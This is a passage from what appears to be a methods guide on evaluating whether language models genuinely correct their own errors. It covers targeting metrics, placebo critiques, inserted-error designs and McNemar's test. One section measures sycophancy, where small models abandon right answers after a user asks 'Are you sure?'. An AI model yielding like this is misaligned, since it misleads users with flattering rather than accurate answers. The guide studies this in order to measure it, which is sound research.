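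### Where the small-model results may not apply

None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. Results from models of up to 7B parameters are weak evidence about them, especially since the penalties for judging answers and for seeing a failed program both shrank as models got larger. For models that check their work while reasoning, the test compares an extra review with fresh attempts that already include some checking.

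Voting may help the newest models less on easy questions, because their answers seldom change from one attempt to the next. If a model repeats almost all of its errors on every attempt, adding more votes won't fix them, and a review that fixes even a few could do better with the same compute.

Voting also works only when answers can match exactly, which rules out most essays and proofs. *RefineBench* (2025) grades answers against checklists instead. Over five turns of self-refinement, GPT-5's pass rate rose by 1.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.8, while GPT-4.1's fell by 1.6. These figures compare revised answers with first answers, so they do not show whether using the same tokens for fresh drafts would have helped more.

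In mathematics, *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a growing number of systems that write, criticise and revise proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) cites one that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Such results show that these systems can do difficult work, but not how much the revision contributes. An evaluator could test this by using the same number of tokens to generate fresh proofs and having the same checker choose among them.

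## Testing whether revisions are aimed at errors

Even if a review beats random switching, a fresh attempt and a majority vote, that doesn't show why it worked, so two further tests examine the mechanism. One measures *targeting*, which is how much more often the model changes wrong answers than right ones. The other replaces the model's critique with a *placebo critique*, which is written like a critique but contains no information about the answer. If the gain remains with the placebo, it didn't come from information in the critique about the answer.

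### Measuring targeting

Targeting is the difference between two change rates:

targeting = (wrong answers changed / wrong answers) − (right answers changed / right answers)

A model that revises a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong answer. If a study doesn't report these changes, the repair rate minus the damage rate gives a minimum for targeting.

Switching answers chosen at random gives an average targeting of zero. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answers, targeting was about nine points.

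Fresh attempts can also produce a positive targeting figure, so a positive figure alone is not evidence that a model finds errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, half easy for the model and half hard, a fresh attempt changes 25% of the right answers. If each item has only one plausible wrong answer, it changes 37.5% of the wrong ones, so targeting is 12.5 points. If the model never gives the same wrong answer twice, a fresh attempt changes all the wrong answers and targeting is 75 points. On open-ended questions, a model can therefore score very high on targeting just by solving everything again.

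### Matching the number of changes

Targeting also depends on how many answers change, so the control should make as many changes as the review did. A *change-matched control* works like this:

1. Count the answers that the review changed, including moves between wrong answers.
2. Go through the items in random order, replacing each first answer with one of that item's fresh attempts. Many replacements will match the first answer and change nothing.
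3. Stop when the number of changed answers equals the review's count.
4. Count the repairs and damages, and calculate targeting.
5. Repeat with about 1,000 random orders to see how much the results vary.

Suppose the review in the earlier example repairs 80 answers and damages 20 on these items, and each item has one plausible wrong answer.

| | Repairs | Damages | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | Targeting |
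|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt at every item | 150 | 150 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 12.5 points |
| Review | 80 | 20 | 20.0% | 3.3% | 16.7 points |
| Change-matched control | 50 | 50 | 12.5% | 8.3% | 4.2 points |

The review's targeting is four times that of a control with the same number of changes, although the review looks only slightly better than a full set of fresh attempts. The control's net result would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about ten answers, so the review's surplus of 60 repairs is far outside the control's range.

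If a review changes more answers than fresh attempts would, the control runs out of items before it matches the review's number of changes. The evaluator can then choose items at random from those where at least one fresh attempt gave a different answer, and use that attempt as the replacement. Because this forces changes, the control's expected gain is no longer zero.

Researchers have also used random-change controls outside question answering. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) compared edits chosen by a language model with random edits across 36 laboratory assays. The two kinds of edits produced about equally good rankings of candidates, with a difference of −0.008 on a transformed correlation scale and a 95% interval from −0.034 to 0.018.

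### Allowing for low confidence

A review can beat the change-matched control without finding any errors if the model mostly changes answers it was already unsure of, because those answers are wrong more often than the rest. In this example, the model changes 5% of the answers it is sure of and 40% of the others, whether or not they are right.

| | Sure | Unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers changed | 27 of 540 | 72 of 180 | 99 of 720 |
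| Wrong answers changed | 3 of 60 | 88 of 220 | 91 of 280 |
| Targeting | 0 | 0 | 19 points |

The model's confidence before the review already partly indicates where its errors are, so an evaluator could use that confidence directly and skip the critique.

To control for this, the evaluator can group items by *agreement*, the share of fresh attempts that match the first answer, and measure targeting within each group. If a model has a 60% chance of repeating its first answer, a fresh attempt changes that answer 40% of the time whether it is right or wrong. Among items with equal agreement, then, fresh attempts show no targeting on average, and neither does a review that responds only to confidence. If a review still changes wrong answers more often than right ones within a group, it is probably doing more than making a fresh attempt or responding to confidence.

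Five attempts per item give only a rough estimate of agreement, so each group will mix items with different true levels of agreement. To check how much this matters, the evaluator can set aside one fresh attempt per item and treat it as the review. Any apparent targeting of errors within the groups is then due to the rough estimate. The evaluator can also weaken the correlation between low confidence and being wrong by inserting known errors into answers.

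### Rejecting an answer and changing it

Some systems separate the decision to reject an answer from the revision, so an evaluator can measure targeting at both stages. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad maths problems with numerical answers, and it got 52 right. Several reviewers then each accepted or rejected the same 100 solutions without seeing the answer key, and Gemini revised each rejected solution after reading the reviewer's critique.

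| | Gemini reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Wrong answers changed | 32 | 24 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 |
| Right answers changed | 3 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% |

Gemini caught more of its errors than gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, did. But it also rejected 35% of its right answers, and only 15% of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 43% for gpt-oss-20b. Its gain of six points was not significant, while the gain of 12 points with gpt-oss-20b was. The difference between the two final scores was not significant either. (A third reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, rejected two answers and changed none, while doubling the token cost.)

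Gemini wrongly rejected 18 correct answers during self-review but kept 15 of them anyway, so the review did little damage. It changed the other three to wrong answers. In one case, the critique included an irrelevant theorem about triangles, and Gemini changed the correct answer, 17, to 7. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen to 43%.

Tanveer attributes the low damage to "revision inertia", but inertia alone doesn't explain why Gemini kept its answer after 15 of 18 false rejections and only nine of 41 justified ones. Gemini may have identified some critiques as wrong. It may also have solved the rejected problems again, which tends to reproduce right answers and replace wrong ones with different wrong ones. When Gemini changed a wrong answer, the new answer was also wrong in 23 of 32 cases.

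On final answers, targeting was 61 points for self-review and 50 for review by gpt-oss-20b, even though gpt-oss-20b led to more repairs and no damages. A high targeting score doesn't by itself make a review useful, because the new answers also have to be right. There was no fresh-attempt control, so it isn't clear how much of the 61 points came from re-solving.

A rate limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and the experiment counted these as acceptances. This could have hidden some false rejections as well as some caught errors. The experiment also doesn't show that gpt-oss-20b's critiques helped. Of the 28 answers it rejected, 27 were wrong, so telling Gemini to solve those problems again without a critique might have produced many of the same repairs and almost no damage.

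### Yielding to pushback

When a user objects to an answer, a model may change it simply to agree, which researchers call *sycophancy*. A model that revises only for this reason will change right answers as readily as wrong ones, so comparing how often it changes each can help separate sycophancy from correction.

*Room to Reconsider* describes four small open models that answered multiple-choice questions and then read "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The message was the same whether the answer was right or wrong. In each comparison, the model answered the same questions under both a short and a long limit on reply length. The last column is the repair rate minus the damage rate.

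| | Token limit | Repair rate | Damage rate | Net gain (points) | Minimum targeting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 | 46.0 |
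| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 256 | 27.3% | 16.9% | +1.2 | 10.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 33.7% | 19.7% | +2.2 | 14.0 |

When allowed longer replies, the models corrected many more errors, while the damage rate changed much less. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make a model look merely sycophantic. Counting apologies would also mislead, because OLMo opened about 80% of its long replies by conceding to the user yet kept about 80% of its right answers.

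Measurements of the models' internal activity support the same conclusion. The first section described a signal shared by corrections and abandoned right answers. With long replies, adding that signal to the model's confidence did not improve prediction over confidence alone. In a separate test where Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, the researcher altered its internal activity to make it keep its answers. This cut the damage rate from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the repair rate from 13.8% to 1.5%.

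Low confidence explains only part of the yielding. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90%, compared with 13.6% of all its right answers.

The main gap in the experiment is that the models gave their first answers without reasoning. The reply to the challenge was their first chance to work through the question, so the gains may come from reasoning rather than reconsidering. A fairer control would let the models reason for up to 1,024 tokens on a fresh attempt, without seeing the earlier answer or the challenge. If accuracy rose as much as it did after the challenge, the challenge would have added nothing to the net gain.

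### Designing a placebo critique

Removing the critique is a weak test of whether its content matters. Bilal and colleagues compared their refinement method with and without the critique stage. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the critique raised accuracy from 27.5% to 32.5% on one set of competition problems and from 0% to 6.7% on AIME 2025. They conclude that critique does more than use extra tokens. But removing the stage removed both its text and its calls to the model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the content from that of extra computation. The AIME gain is also only two problems out of 30, and the gain on the other set would be two problems if that set had 40.

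A placebo keeps the extra text. The evaluator saves the model's first answers and real critiques, then runs the revision step again with different critiques in their place. There are several useful versions:

- A generic critique has the same length and layout as the real one but contains only advice that could apply to any answer, such as "check each step".
- A mismatched critique is a real one that the model wrote for another item.
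- A mismatched critique with the same verdict comes from another item where the model reached the same conclusion, either that there was an error or that there was none.

A critique's verdict can show which answers to change, and its details can show how to fix them. Shuffling all the critiques destroys both kinds of information. The last version shuffles them only among items with the same verdict, which leaves the verdicts in place and tests the details. In Tanveer's experiment, for example, this would show whether gpt-oss-20b's explanations helped or whether its rejections were enough.

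If the real critiques produce a gain of six points and the placebos produce five, most of the gain came from something other than the critiques' content. If the placebos produce no gain, the content probably mattered. Even then, the evaluator should check how often the model changed its answers. A critique about a different problem may be so obviously irrelevant that the model ignores it, and the test would then compare revising with not revising.

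Placebos can also leak information. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that repeated a software command after seeing it fail. Its placebo showed them a different failed command that shared most of its text with the original, so the placebo also encouraged copying. The paper suggests using a failure from an unrelated command. If the placebo is a critique, the evaluator should check whether it states the right answer or option letter.

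### Placebo tests in code repair

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, used placebos to test whether small coding models learn from error messages. The feedback came from running programs, so this was not intrinsic self-correction, but the design would also work for a model's own critiques. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had four tries at each of 40 hard programming tasks. A separate program, the controller, learned from errors during the run and used them to write the repair prompts. İşcan set the comparisons and pass marks in advance.

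| Information in the repair prompt | Tasks solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Neutral text in place of the error facts | 12 |
| Real error facts | 10 |
| Error facts from another task | 8 |
| Baseline, with no learning during the run | 7 |

The real feedback had to beat the baseline by at least three tasks and each placebo by at least five to count as evidence that its content mattered. It beat the baseline by exactly three but did worse than the neutral placebo by two. Without the placebo comparison, the result might have looked like a small benefit from error feedback.

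İşcan also tried training the model on the error information. One version was trained on 1,964 examples, each matching a task and a failed program with the program's errors. A placebo version was trained on the same errors shuffled between tasks. The real version solved eight tasks, the same as the model without this training, and the placebo version solved ten.

These results are too noisy to show that a repair prompt's content is useless. A paired comparison depends only on the tasks that one version solved and the other failed, and each preregistered comparison of repair prompts had six to eight of those. With seven such tasks, all seven would have to favour the real feedback for a one-sided test to be significant at the 5% level. For the same reason, the neutral placebo's lead over the baseline doesn't show that the form of a repair prompt helps. İşcan does not claim that the versions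 are equivalent. A task also counted as solved if its program passed the public tests, since İşcan had planned to run the hidden ones only if the real feedback passed.

The first neutral prompt in the pilot failed as a placebo because it removed the task description along with the error facts. This would have made the real feedback look helpful even if the error facts made no difference. İşcan noticed this and restored the task description before the main run.

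A larger experiment by İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found that content did matter. It covered 290 combinations of model and task in which eight earlier attempts had all failed, and a solution had to pass hidden tests too. The reported differences imply these totals:

| Information available to the model | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Failed program and real test results | 26 |
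| Failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |
| Original task only (blind resampling) | 26 |

Real test results beat the generic placebo by 15, a significant difference, but only brought the model back to the level of blind resampling. A critique can therefore contain useful information and still be no better than starting again. The advantage over the placebo may not be stable, because it reversed in a small separate sample. In follow-up tests on harder tasks, the two most informative kinds of feedback tied with a placebo.

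### Changing course within an answer

Models that reason at length sometimes write "wait" partway through and switch to another method. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether these shifts help, using more than a million solutions to maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o marked a shift only if the text contained both an explicit cue, such as "wait", and a real change of approach.

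Shifts appeared in about 6% of the solutions. On maths, solutions with a shift were much less accurate in every model:

| | Solutions with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

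d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning rather than a way for models to correct themselves. The figures do count against treating "wait" as a sign of insight, but they don't show that shifting does harm. Hard problems probably cause more shifts and more errors. An analysis that compared solutions to the same problem narrowed the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B from about 18 points to eight. Even on a single problem, a model is more likely to change course when its first approach is going badly, which is what good targeting would look like. A direct test would restart each solution from just before the shift many times and compare the runs that changed course with runs made to continue.

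The researchers also ran each problem a second time with an added prompt: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's maths accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Fresh attempts with the original prompt would produce about equal numbers of each, so chance doesn't explain the gain. On crosswords the counts were 5,380 and 5,004, close to what chance would produce. The prompt also raised Qwen2.5-7B's maths accuracy by 6.0 points, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.2.

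The gain was largest where the model had been most uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. In a slightly larger set of maths runs, the 20% with the highest entropy gained 15.4 points, compared with 5.8 for the rest.

Part of that difference could be regression to the mean. The entropy and the baseline accuracy both came from the first attempts, and an attempt that happens to go badly may have both high entropy and a wrong answer. A second attempt would then tend to do better even without the added sentence. Measuring entropy on separate runs would remove this problem, and running the second attempt without the added sentence would show how much the sentence contributed.

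The study's other analyses give mixed support for using uncertainty to decide when a model should reconsider. On maths, after controlling for the problem and whether the first answer was right, higher entropy had no clear link with second-attempt accuracy in either Qwen model and a slightly negative link in Llama. A smaller test of three other prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B found a strong positive link. Triggered reconsideration helped some models on maths, but the evidence that it works best under high uncertainty is weaker than the 15.4-point gain suggests.

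### Puzzles with checkable answers

The strongest evidence for self-correction among these experiments comes from the 234 logic puzzles about true-or-false variables that Stav and colleagues used. Converting the reported percentages into counts gives:

| | Accuracy before and after | Repairs | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6%, 65.0% | 76 of 153 | 5 of 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7%, 82.9% | 53 of 92 | 1 of 142 |
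| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6%, 93.6% | 42 of 57 | 0 of 177 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6%, 92.7% | 34 of 50 | 1 of 184 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0%, 100% | 7 of 7 | 0 of 227 |

Stav and colleagues report that review damaged at most 2.1% of answers, as a share of all the puzzles. For Mistral, this amounts to 6% of the answers that were right at first, which is still very low. Across the five models, review repaired 212 answers and damaged seven.

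As with Haiku's results in the first section, random switching and fresh attempts with the original prompt can't explain these counts. A model that simply gave in to criticism would have abandoned many more right answers.

The gains could still come from more computation, or from the instruction to check each clause, which appeared only in the review prompt. Stav and colleagues say they checked that the review prompt added no new task information or constraints, and the puzzle's rules were the same. But checking instructions can help even if they add no facts about the puzzle, so fresh attempts with the same instructions might have scored just as well.

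The low damage is harder to explain that way. Mistral got 65% of the puzzles right after review. If it had solved every puzzle afresh at that rate, regardless of its first result, it would have lost about 28 of its 81 right answers instead of five. The puzzles it solved on the first attempt were probably easier, which would explain some of the gap. Still, the models seem to have checked their first solutions and kept those that worked.

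Results on BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, give this reading some support. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it was to verify answers to each of 23 tasks. Review tended to help more on tasks rated easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65), while starting accuracy had almost no relation to the gain. The pattern has exceptions, including the largest gain, 16 points, which came on logic-grid puzzles that the two models rated fairly hard to verify.

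In Codenames, a word game with no single right answer, Haiku changed 98.7% of its clues on review, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Because it changed nearly every clue, its revisions could hardly have been selective.

A resampling control for the logic puzzles would have the models start afresh with the clause-by-clause instructions and as many tokens as the original answer and review combined. A placebo could go further by keeping the review prompt but replacing the model's proposed solution with a random assignment of the same variables. If accuracy rose as much with the random assignment as with the model's own solution, the models would have been solving the puzzles again with better instructions, and their first answers would not have helped.

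## Inserting known errors to test for repair

Most of the tests so far used the model's own errors, and studying only those errors introduces regression to the mean. Inserting an error into a correct solution avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which solutions are wrong. The experimenter also knows what the error is, where it is, and how the model performs without it.

### The design in steps

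1. Have the model answer each question several times, and keep the questions it nearly always gets right.
2. Take a correct solution to each and change one step. Check that following the change leads to a wrong final answer.
3. Either cut the solution off after the changed step and let the model continue, or carry the error through to the final answer and ask for a review.
4. Do the same with the untouched solution.
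5. Have the model answer the question afresh, with no draft.
6. Record the final answer and whether the model names the faulty step.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, changed numbers in the models' reasoning and checked by hand that each change would lead to a wrong answer if left uncorrected. All three models they tested recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. GPT-4 recovered most often when the right number still appeared elsewhere in the text, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. Measured recovery rates therefore depend heavily on which errors the experimenter chooses.

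The untouched solutions need a separate score because selecting for success also causes regression to the mean. A question that a model gets right 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of passing a screen that requires five correct answers in a row.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, in paired runs with and without an inserted fault. In the runs with the fault, an action such as a payment went through, but the agent received an error message instead of a confirmation. Two small Llama models succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 runs without the fault and in 1,124 of the matching runs with it. In all 474 pairs where the run without the fault failed, the run with it also failed, so chance variation between runs probably explains little of the drop.

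### Repairing a draft or ignoring it

A right final answer doesn't show that the model found the error, because it may have ignored the draft and solved the problem again. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) separated these cases by changing one step in solutions that Gemma-2-9B had got right, cutting the text off there and having the model continue. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

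| | Usual accuracy | Right answer, error not mentioned | Right answer, error named | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Counting only final answers would give a 96% recovery rate on GSM8K, although the model almost never mentioned the error. The problems were probably easy enough for it to solve without relying on the altered step. On BIG-Bench Hard, some of the wrong answers may be due to chance, because Jia and Mu kept questions after a single correct answer from the model.

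The two middle columns depend on what the evaluator counts as naming an error. Jia and Mu had another model sort the recoveries under four sets of instructions, and the share classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89%. Two people then labelled 500 continuations. They agreed with each other on 97% but with the study's main labels on only 76%, mostly because the model judge had counted silent recoveries as corrections. It helps to use a strict definition that requires the model to identify the faulty step, not just write "wait".

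The evaluator should also count how often the model reports a fault in the unaltered solutions. Suppose a model scores 95% on fresh attempts and on unaltered solutions, but 60% on drafts with an inserted error. It names and corrects the error in 25% of the altered drafts, and reports a nonexistent fault in 2% of the unaltered ones. The named corrections are then good evidence that it finds errors. In another 35% of the altered drafts, it reaches the right answer without naming the error, so it could have repaired the draft silently or started again. It can't have started again on every altered draft, or it would have scored about 95% on them.

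### Altered openings

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied this design to seven models in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama-3.1-405B then altered the opening, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping an operator, and the tested model continued as if it had written the altered text. In a second version, all the models continued from the same altered openings, written by a model outside the test.

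| | GSM8K, no error | Error in own opening | Error in other model's opening | MATH-500, no error | Error in own opening | Error in other model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% | 20.6% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 45.4% | 14.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% | 57.8% | 25.4% | 28.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% | 85.5% | 61.6% | 50.8% |
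| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% | 75.0% | 52.2% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% | 85.1% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 91.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

R1, a reasoning model, lost little. With errors in their own openings, the other six lost an average of 61.6 points on GSM8K: 78 for the three smallest and 45 for the three larger ones. (The paper gives 41.7 for the larger ones, but its own scores average to 45.1.)

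Silver and colleagues conclude that models may be better at intrinsic self-correction than earlier work suggested. Scores above 40% from ordinary models such as Llama 3.3 support this, but they don't separate corrections in which the model names the error from silent ones. They would also include any alterations that didn't affect the answer. Such alterations might explain why most models kept more of their usual score on the harder MATH-500 problems, since competition solutions tend to be longer and the first 100 tokens may contain less of the working.

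In one published example, Llama writes that overtime pays 1.5 times the normal rate, then corrects this to 1.2. The correction is real but easy, because the right number was still in the question.

QwQ's score on GSM8K fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when another model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ starts questioning its own work only when the text is in its usual style. An inserted passage can therefore change the result through its style as well as its error.

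### The same error in a different place

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same errors in the model's own reply and in the user's message. The *blind spot* is the drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's reply, as a percentage of accuracy when it is in the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 20% when it is in its own reply, the blind spot is 75%.

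Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average and raised accuracy by 156%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy, for example, rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it scored with that mode on. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

These results show that the models often failed to fix errors they had the knowledge to fix. Tsui traces this to training data, since common sets of example conversations contain almost no self-corrections. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.

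It is less clear that authorship explains the gap. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from the beginning, but an error in its own reply may come at the end of a finished answer, where the natural next step is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation. A third condition could separate them by leaving the error in the model's finished reply and adding a neutral user message such as "Please continue". If that closed the gap, the cause would be the lack of a new turn rather than authorship.

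The benchmark contains only faulty solutions, so it can't show how many right answers a model would change to wrong ones after "Wait" is added. Adding the word to solutions without inserted errors would measure that.

### Errors that agents made themselves

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, used natural errors but kept the advantage of knowing exactly what was wrong. Ten models attempted tasks such as changing a customer's phone settings. The researchers screened both successful and failed attempts for errors and saved the state of the software just after 129 of them. Twelve models, including the original ten, then continued from these points with four levels of help. A complete recovery meant fixing the error and finishing the task, and in some settings also telling the user about the error. Adding up the three task collections gives these totals, each out of 1,437 runs:

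| Help given | Error fixed at the end | Complete recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 22 |
| Told that an earlier action was a mistake | 33 | 27 |
| Told which action | 33 | 24 |
| Given a repair plan | 151 | 72 |

The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a plan. For most models, pointing out the faulty action made almost no difference, so failing to notice the error was not their only problem. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) attributes failed self-correction in four small models mainly to not noticing errors while writing. Those models still solved fewer than 40% of problems when the error's location was known.

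Starting the task again doesn't remove a duplicate payment, so a lucky fresh attempt is less likely to be mistaken for a repair than it is in a maths test. Final success is still a poor measure of repair, because 40 of 84 successful runs in one collection left the original error in place.

Dokme and colleagues also checked whether models failed to recover because they lacked competence. Before the test, they found a working fix for 57 of the errors and proved that 15 had none. Twelve of the 57 fixable errors were never fixed by any model. In a separate control, software fixed the error on 18 tasks and ten models continued from there. The models finished the task 44.4 percentage points more often than when they continued unaided from the error. They did at least as well as when they started the task from scratch, so the error had been a large part of the difficulty.

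Of the 168 runs that had a repair plan and fixed the error at some point, 18 later undid the fix. Even when the software had supplied the fix, 20 of 180 runs undid it at least once, and 17 of those ended with it undone. An evaluator should therefore score the final state as well as the first correction.

### Are inserted errors realistic?

The main objection to inserted errors is that they are often shallow, and often steps that the model would not have written. A model's own error is usually a step that it treated as plausible in that context, and the step may seem just as plausible when the model checks its answer.

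*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) provides the best evidence for this objection. Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained three small models to recognise and correct inserted errors in multiplication and sudoku, then tested them on natural errors made by versions trained only on correct solutions. On sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of inserted ones.

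For multiplication, the program that generated the inserted errors could exactly reproduce more than 95% of a sample of natural errors. Matching the form of natural errors was therefore not enough, probably because natural errors occur where the model is prone to making them. The gap may be smaller in models that haven't been trained on inserted errors.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some newer models can tell when text in their own turn was not theirs, which further complicates this kind of test.

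One response is to make the inserted errors more natural. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) describes changes to numbers and operators based on mistakes in the tested model's own output. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this only partly solves the problem. Silver and colleagues, who accept that their errors may have been too easy, propose inserting wrong steps that the model itself considers highly probable. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

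Tsui defends inserted errors for a different reason. When a model leaves its own error uncorrected, it may lack the knowledge to fix it. If it fixes the same error in a user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure. Jia and Mu add that deployed models often receive wrong steps they didn't write, from search results, tools or other models, so inserted errors are a fair test of how they handle those.

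Tests with inserted errors can support claims that a model can repair a certain kind of error, or that one prompt leads to more repairs than another on the same errors. If a model reliably solves a problem but builds on an obvious inserted error, it probably isn't checking its work.

Researchers need to test a model on natural errors to find out how many of its own errors it repairs, or whether review will raise its accuracy. Tsui says the 64.5% blind spot is a property of the controlled test and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use. Models fixed between 4.3% and 10.8% of their own natural errors when those errors were presented as a user's. Some of those fixes may also be fresh attempts that happened to be right.

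An evaluator can combine some advantages of both designs by using a model's occasional errors. If a model solves a problem in nine out of ten attempts, the failed attempt contains a natural error, and the model's success rate on the problem is known. The evaluator can cut the failed solution off just after the first wrong step, let the model continue from there many times, and compare the results with continuations from just before that step. This method leaves out errors the model makes on every attempt.

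## A complete evaluation worked through with numbers

The evaluation in this section is invented because studies seldom publish all the counts required in the earlier sections. It includes every control described so far except a placebo critique.

### The design and the counts

A language model answers 1,000 four-option questions, each from a separate source and none chosen for its difficulty. The model then critiques and revises every answer without access to the answer key. The first prompt contains the same instructions as the review prompt, except for the request for a review. The grading software can read every answer.

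The evaluator also collects two controls. One is a fresh attempt at every question, using the original prompt and the same settings. The other is a majority vote among fresh attempts that together use as many tokens as the first answer, critique and revision combined.

The model gets 620 first answers right, and the vote gets 668 right. The other results are:

| | Fresh attempt | Review |
|---|---|---|
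| Right-right | 552 | 560 |
| Right-wrong (damage) | 68 | 60 |
| Wrong-right (repair) | 70 | 95 |
| Wrong-wrong | 310 | 285 |
| Right in total | 622 | 655 |
| Repair rate | 18.4% | 25.0% |
| Damage rate | 11.0% | 9.7% |

Forced random switching can't explain the review's counts. If it made 60 of the 620 right answers wrong, it would correct only about 12 of the 380 wrong ones.

### McNemar's test

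The review raised the score by 35 answers. To find out how easily chance could produce that gain, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, from *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947). The test uses only the questions that one set of answers gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest add equally to both scores.

There are 155 such questions here, 95 repairs and 60 damages. If the review made no difference on average, each would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference between heads and tails in 155 tosses has an average of zero and a variance of 155. McNemar's statistic is the squared difference divided by this variance:

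statistic = (repairs − damages)² / (repairs + damages) = 35² / 155 = 7.9

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 7.9 or more about 0.5% of the time, so p is about 0.005.

Statistical software often offers several versions of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios. They advise against the "exact" and "continuity correction" versions because both miss too many real differences. They recommend either the simple formula above or the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value to make the test less strict.

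The choice between the simple, mid-p and exact versions of the test matters most when few answers change. In one published example, seven children developed a lung problem after a transplant and one recovered from it. The simple formula gives p = 0.034, the mid-p version 0.039 and the exact version 0.070. In the invented evaluation, all three versions lead to the same conclusions.

### Comparing the review with the fresh attempt

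The first test shows that accuracy rose. To credit the review for the rise, the evaluator has to assume that a second answer without a review would have scored the same as the first. This assumption is reasonable for an unselected set of questions like this one, but not for every test.

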